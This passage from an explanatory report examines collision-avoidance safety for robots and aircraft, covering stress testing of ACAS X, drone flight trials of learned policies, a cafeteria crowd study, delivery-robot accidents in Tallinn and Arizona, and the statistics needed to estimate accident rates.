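Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so their logarithms add up, and the most likely sequence that ends in a failure scores highest. Suppose the cleaner in the example room walks straight with probability 90% each second, and turns left or right with probability 5% each. A five-second collision that needs one particular turn has a probability of 3.3%, and one that needs three particular turns has a probability of 0.01%, so the first scores higher.

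Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the collision avoidance system for airliners. The simulator combines models of sensors, pilots and aircraft. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the search controls these models indirectly, by picking seeds for the simulator's random number generators. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

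The search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so an instruction to climb brought them closer together. In some encounters with three aircraft, each received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system told all three to fly at the same climb rate. ACAS X's developers already knew of this problem, which comes from coordinating aircraft in pairs.

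The team also searched for cases in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. It kept the 27,000 highest-scoring sequences from 2,700 starting situations and found 28 such cases among them. A search for cases in which TCAS failed but ACAS X did not found 39.

These numbers do not measure how often failures occur in use. In almost six million simulated encounters without a search, a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision in 0.017%. The 18% from the search is about a thousand times higher because the program chose the pilots' movements to bring the aircraft together. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters. To estimate how often failures occur, engineers have to sample encounters in proportion to how often they happen, or correct for having sampled too many dangerous ones. Actual collisions are far rarer than near collisions, and Katz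 and colleagues put the rate for jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours.

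## Trials with physical robots and accidents in public places

GCBF+ and the distilled policy of Gadipudi and colleagues have both flown groups of small drones. There was one contact in the flights the two teams counted. In both cases a laptop prepared each drone's observations, so the flights tested the policies and the drones' control, but not whether drones can detect one another. Delivery robots must detect their surroundings themselves, and some have had accidents.

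### How a laptop stood in for sensors

Both teams used the Crazyflie, a quadrotor so small that the propellers of two drones touch only when their centres are 13 cm apart. In the flights of Gadipudi and colleagues, the following happened every 0.1 s:

1. A motion capture system measured the position of every drone.
2. A laptop converted these positions to the scale of the simulation and built a separate observation for each drone, leaving out everything beyond its sensing radius.
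3. The trained network turned each observation into an acceleration.
4. The laptop worked out where an ideal double integrator would go with that acceleration, and sent the result to the drone as a target.
5. A conventional controller flew the drone to the target.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar loop, which ran 50 times a second. Their drones located themselves using four base stations around the flight area and reported their positions and velocities to the laptop. The drones carried no laser scanners, so the laptop calculated what a scanner would have measured.

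One computer made all the decisions, but it based each one only on what a single drone could have observed, so these were fair tests of decentralised decisions. They did not test imperfect sensing, because no drone ever missed a neighbour, mistook a bucket for a drone or lost sight of anything behind an obstacle.

The distilled policy also received better velocity information than a sensor could provide, because the laptop supplied the velocities it had commanded. A drone on its own would have to estimate a neighbour's velocity from successive positions. With position errors of 5 cm, this estimate could easily be off by more than the drones' top speed of about 0.4 m/s.

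That speed was low because Gadipudi and colleagues shrank the simulated arena to 3.75 m across and the sensing radius to 1.125 m, and ran everything at half speed. Two drones flying at each other at top speed would have 1.3 s between detection and contact, and the corridor formula, with a delay of 0.1 s, requires a sensing radius of only 0.44 m. Flying slowly also makes delays less harmful, since a lag of 0.1 s takes up the same share of an encounter as 0.05 s would in the simulation. The small arena makes position errors more harmful. An error of 5 cm in the laboratory corresponds to 13 cm in the simulation, which is more than the 10 cm margin that the policy learned to keep from obstacles.

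### Forty exchanges with GCBF+

Zhang and colleagues placed up to eight drones in a circle and had each one swap places with the drone opposite. To measure reliability, they repeated the swap 32 times with six drones and had no collisions. They then added large fixed obstacles, and six drones completed all eight trials.

By the rule of three, the 32 trials are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 9%. For the eight trials, which are too few for the rule, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 31%. No trial used more than eight drones, the number of agents in training, so the trials provide little evidence about crowds like those in the simulations, where up to a fifth of more than 1,000 agents collided.

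In another test, a person carried a drone on a tripod around the flight area while the other drones exchanged places. The carried drone had the same size and top speed as the flying ones, and their controller had no information about where it would go next. The flying drones kept clear of it. The theorem behind GCBF+ does not cover this case, because it assumes that every agent follows the policy, and the carried drone did not. However, the person moved it arbitrarily and did not chase the other drones, and the team illustrates the test without giving the number of trials.

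The last test had moving goals. Four drones took off from four wheeled robots that were driving in a circle, and each had to land on the robot opposite its own. All four landed without a collision. For this test, the team steered the drones towards their goals with a controller designed to follow an accelerating target, instead of the usual simple one.

### The flight that ended in contact

Gadipudi and colleagues flew two kinds of policy a total of 18 times without a filter, and 17 flights had no contact. In eight of the flights, each drone received the whole scene, so only the other ten tested local sensing.

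| What each drone observed | Drones and obstacles | Flights | Flights with contact | Smallest distance between centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local surroundings | 3 drones, 4 scattered obstacles | 6 | 0 | 25 cm |
| Local surroundings | 3 drones, 4 obstacles in a spread-out row | 1 | 0 | 19 cm |
| Local surroundings | 3 drones, 4 obstacles in a tight row | 1 | 1 | contact |
| Local surroundings | 5 drones, 2 obstacles | 2 | 0 | 20 cm |
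| Whole scene | 3 drones, 2 or 4 obstacles | 8 | 0 | 18 cm |

In the tight row, two drones met in the central opening. The policy gave them targets that moved closer together until the drones touched. The team therefore attributes the collision to the policy and not to the drones' control, which kept them within 2.4 cm of their targets 95% of the time. Two of the three drones still reached their goals.

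The same training method had produced no collisions in 300 simulated runs with three drones and four obstacles. In those runs, drones using policies with local sensing tended to wait at narrow gaps, so some never arrived. The simulator generated new obstacles for every run, so it may seldom have produced a row with one narrow gap and two drones heading for it from opposite sides. The team flew that layout only once, and one flight is not enough to tell whether the contact was bad luck or would happen every time.

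There was one contact in ten flights under local sensing, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the contact rate is 39%. This limit assumes the flights were a random sample, but the team chose the layouts.

The count also depends on how the team represented obstacles. Each obstacle was a stack of buckets with a radius of 16 cm, but the laptop gave the policy a figure of 30 cm, to allow for the drone's size, its control errors and differences between the laboratory and the simulation. In four of the 18 flights, a drone's disc entered one of these enlarged obstacles. The simulator would have counted each of those as a collision, although no propeller came within 3 cm of a bucket. The padding worked as intended, but the flights reproduced the simulated safety record less closely than the figure of 17 out of 18 suggests.

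The drones had no such padding against each other. Scaled to the laboratory, the discs used to train the policy had a radius of 5.6 cm, so two discs would touch when their centers were 11.3 cm apart, while real propellers touch at 13 cm. The margin the policy learned to keep may have made up the difference. In the flights without contact, the closest drones under local sensing had about 6 cm between their propellers. A position error of 5 cm, as in the scanner tests of Pulicken and colleagues, could have used up most of that gap.

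Neither team flew a classical geometric method such as ORCA through the same layouts. The flights therefore show that these policies can control real drones, but not that they are safer than a geometric method.

### Robots that detect people for themselves

Some physical tests used on-board sensing. The drones tested by Loquercio and colleagues and by Mandaokar and Rinner relied on cameras or radar, but each flew alone. The wheeled robot tested by Gong and colleagues used a laser scanner. One of its failures occurred because it did not detect moving obstacles, which could not have happened if a laptop had supplied perfect positions.

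Fan and colleagues moved their laser policy from simulation to several kinds of physical robots, whose shapes and motion differed from those of the simulated ones. They also sent a single robot through a dense crowd, and it did not get stuck. Everett and colleagues drove a robot among pedestrians at walking speed. These trials were mainly demonstrations. They show that a policy trained in simulation can work with real sensors, which was far from certain beforehand, but they do not give a collision rate.

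For a larger test among people, Trautman and three colleagues took a robot to a university cafeteria and published the results of 488 runs in 2015. They wanted to find out whether planning on people's cooperation, Trautman's remedy for freezing, works in a real crowd. They compared

- a planner that predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together;
- an extended version that also allows for several possible goals for each person;
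- a planner that predicts people separately and ignores cooperation;
- a reactive planner based on the dynamic window approach (DWA);
- a human driving the robot by remote control.

The planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the extended cooperative planner, and twice as often as the simpler cooperative one. At densities approaching 0.8 people per m², the extended planner did about as well as the human drivers. The reactive planner was inadequate above 0.55 people per m².

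At a density of 0.8 people per m², an average of 2.5 people are within a metre of the robot. That is almost six times the density of the CrowdNav++ benchmark, though well below the 2.33 people per m² of the densest simulated arena. The cafeteria results therefore support the freezing argument at a density that many simulations never reach, but they do not show that people always cooperate.

The cooperative planners in the cafeteria study were statistical models, not neural networks trained by trial and error, so the study does not show whether learned policies are safer than classical ones. If one method hit somebody in 10% of runs and the other in 5%, researchers would need about 430 runs with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Gong and colleagues' ten trips and the 18 drone flights were too few to detect a difference of that size.

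### A red light in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October 2026, a delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, while the light was red. The driver of an approaching city bus braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. The bus also hit the robot. The municipal transport company said up to nine people were injured.

Two days after the accident, the Estonian public broadcaster ERR reported that the robot had caused it and left before the police arrived (Loštšin, 2026, *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*). *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (Daily Baltic, 2026), which relays another ERR report, adds that the bus driver and other road users had noticed the robot approaching. A board member of the transport company told ERR that the police still had to establish what had happened. Wilkins (2026),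 in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, later wrote of "at least nine" injured passengers, although nine was the transport company's upper figure.

Starship Technologies, which operated the robot, says the robot misread the signal. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reports that the company blames the lighting at night, an illuminated advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals line up at that junction. Starship also disputes that the robot fled. Its data show the robot moving to a safe place beside the road and staying there for several minutes. Both accounts could be true if the robot drove off after those minutes but before the police came.

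According to Starship, the robot first misread the traffic light. Even a policy that avoids neighbours perfectly can enter a road at the wrong time if another program misclassifies the light as green. A robot that has misread a signal can still avoid an accident if it detects the bus and waits. The public accounts do not explain why this robot didn't. It may have missed the bus, misjudged its speed, or detected it and expected it to stop for the light.

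A second check makes accidents much rarer only if it fails independently of the first. Suppose a robot misreads one crossing signal in 10,000 and misses one approaching vehicle in 1,000. If the errors are independent, they occur together at most once in ten million crossings. If glare from an advertisement causes both, they could occur together as often as once in 10,000 crossings.

Supervision may also have played a part, since it is unclear from the available accounts whether a person approved the crossing or moved the robot afterwards. Starship sent its robots around the junction while it investigated, which prevents a repeat there but not at other junctions with similarly arranged lights.

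It is also unclear whether a learned policy made the decision to cross. Starship trains AI models on records of past crossings, according to estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*, but those models might recognise signals, detect vehicles, choose movements or do all three. The accident is therefore evidence about a complete delivery system in a street and does not show that learned collision avoidance failed.

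### Why stopping is not always safe

The people hurt in Tallinn were bus passengers, injured by the braking rather than by the impact with the robot. They would still have fallen if the driver had managed to stop just short of the robot, but the encounter would have counted as a success if only collisions were measured.

Suppose a bus travels at 40 km/h and its driver takes a second to react. Braking as hard as possible, at 6 m/s², the bus needs about 21 m to stop. Braking gently, at 1.5 m/s², it needs about 52 m. If a robot enters the road when the bus is between 21 and 52 m away, the driver can avoid hitting it only by braking hard enough to endanger standing passengers.

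Passive safety does not help here, because a robot that stops in the bus's lane is at rest but still forces the driver to brake. Passive friendly safety would help more because it leaves other agents room to stop, but engineers would have to calculate that room for gentle braking rather than maximum braking.

Crossing a road requires a far longer sensing range than the laboratory does. A bus at 40 km/h travels 56 m in the 5 s a robot might take to cross. To cross without relying on the signal or the driver, the robot has to detect vehicles at least that far away, and further if it allows for speeding. With the 4 m scanner from the example room, it would have to rely entirely on the signal.

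### Two other reported collisions

In an earlier accident in Tallinn, in April 2020, a delivery robot struck the right wheel of a bus that was turning into another street. ERR reported the collision, and Daily Baltic also mentions it. Nobody was hurt. This looks more like a failure of avoidance than the red-light accident does, but the account gives no cause. A turning bus is hard for many of the methods tested in simulation because its rear wheels cut the corner, so it needs a different space from a disc moving in a straight line.

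Wilkins reports that a 73-year-old woman in Arizona is suing Starship, alleging that one of its robots pushed her to the ground and then rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. If her allegations are true, the robot failed to avoid her and then failed to react to the contact. It would not even have met the standard of passive safety, because it was moving each time it hit her.

The repeated contact would also be a situation that crowd simulations leave out. If a run ends at the first collision, the policy never has to deal with someone it has just knocked over. Even if the run continues, the simulated pedestrians are discs that cannot fall. As in the Tallinn case, it is unclear from the news report whether a trained network controlled the robot's movements.

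### Many crossings, but no accident rate

Starship's fleet has operated far more than the robots in any trial. According to estonia.ee, it has 2,700 robots in 270 locations, which together cross roads 100,000 times a day, or about 37 times per robot. The company has collected data from about 200 million crossings.

With so many crossings, even a very low error rate would produce frequent errors. If one crossing in a million ended in an accident, the fleet would have one every ten days. If the upper limit of 0.17% from Gadipudi and colleagues' simulated runs applied to each crossing, the fleet could have up to about 170 collisions a day. A simulated run is a different task from a road crossing, but the comparison shows that a public fleet needs much more evidence than a laboratory study usually provides.

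Starship's fleet could in principle supply that evidence. Its robots make three million crossings a month, and that many without an accident would put the accident rate below one in a million. This holds only if the crossings are independent, however, and the robots cross the same roads repeatedly. If an advertisement makes one signal hard to read after dark, every evening crossing at that junction carries the same risk. The average accident rate over 270 locations could be very low while one junction remained dangerous.

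An accident rate also needs a complete count of accidents. Press reports are a poor substitute, because an injured bus passenger is much more likely to make the news than a robot that bumps into someone's leg. The Machine Record's entry on the Tallinn accident is based on four press reports and has no regulator's or court's document attached. Dividing the known accidents by 200 million crossings could therefore give a rate that is far too low.

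The count also depends on definitions. The Tallinn accident involved one collision and up to nine injured people, but the robot did not hit a pedestrian. A rate per crossing would include it, but a rate of collisions with pedestrians would not. If the allegations are true, the Arizona case might involve several contacts but only one injured person, and it may not have happened on a crossing. For accidents on pavements, distance travelled would be a better basis than the number of crossings, but the fleet figures do not include distance.

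A collision rate can be calculated for jet airliners because there are records of both collisions and hours flown. A comparable figure for delivery robots would require operators to report every contact, every case in which somebody had to brake or jump aside, the distance travelled, and the number of times a remote operator stepped in. Investigators would also need to know which program made each decision to determine how often a learned policy was at fault.
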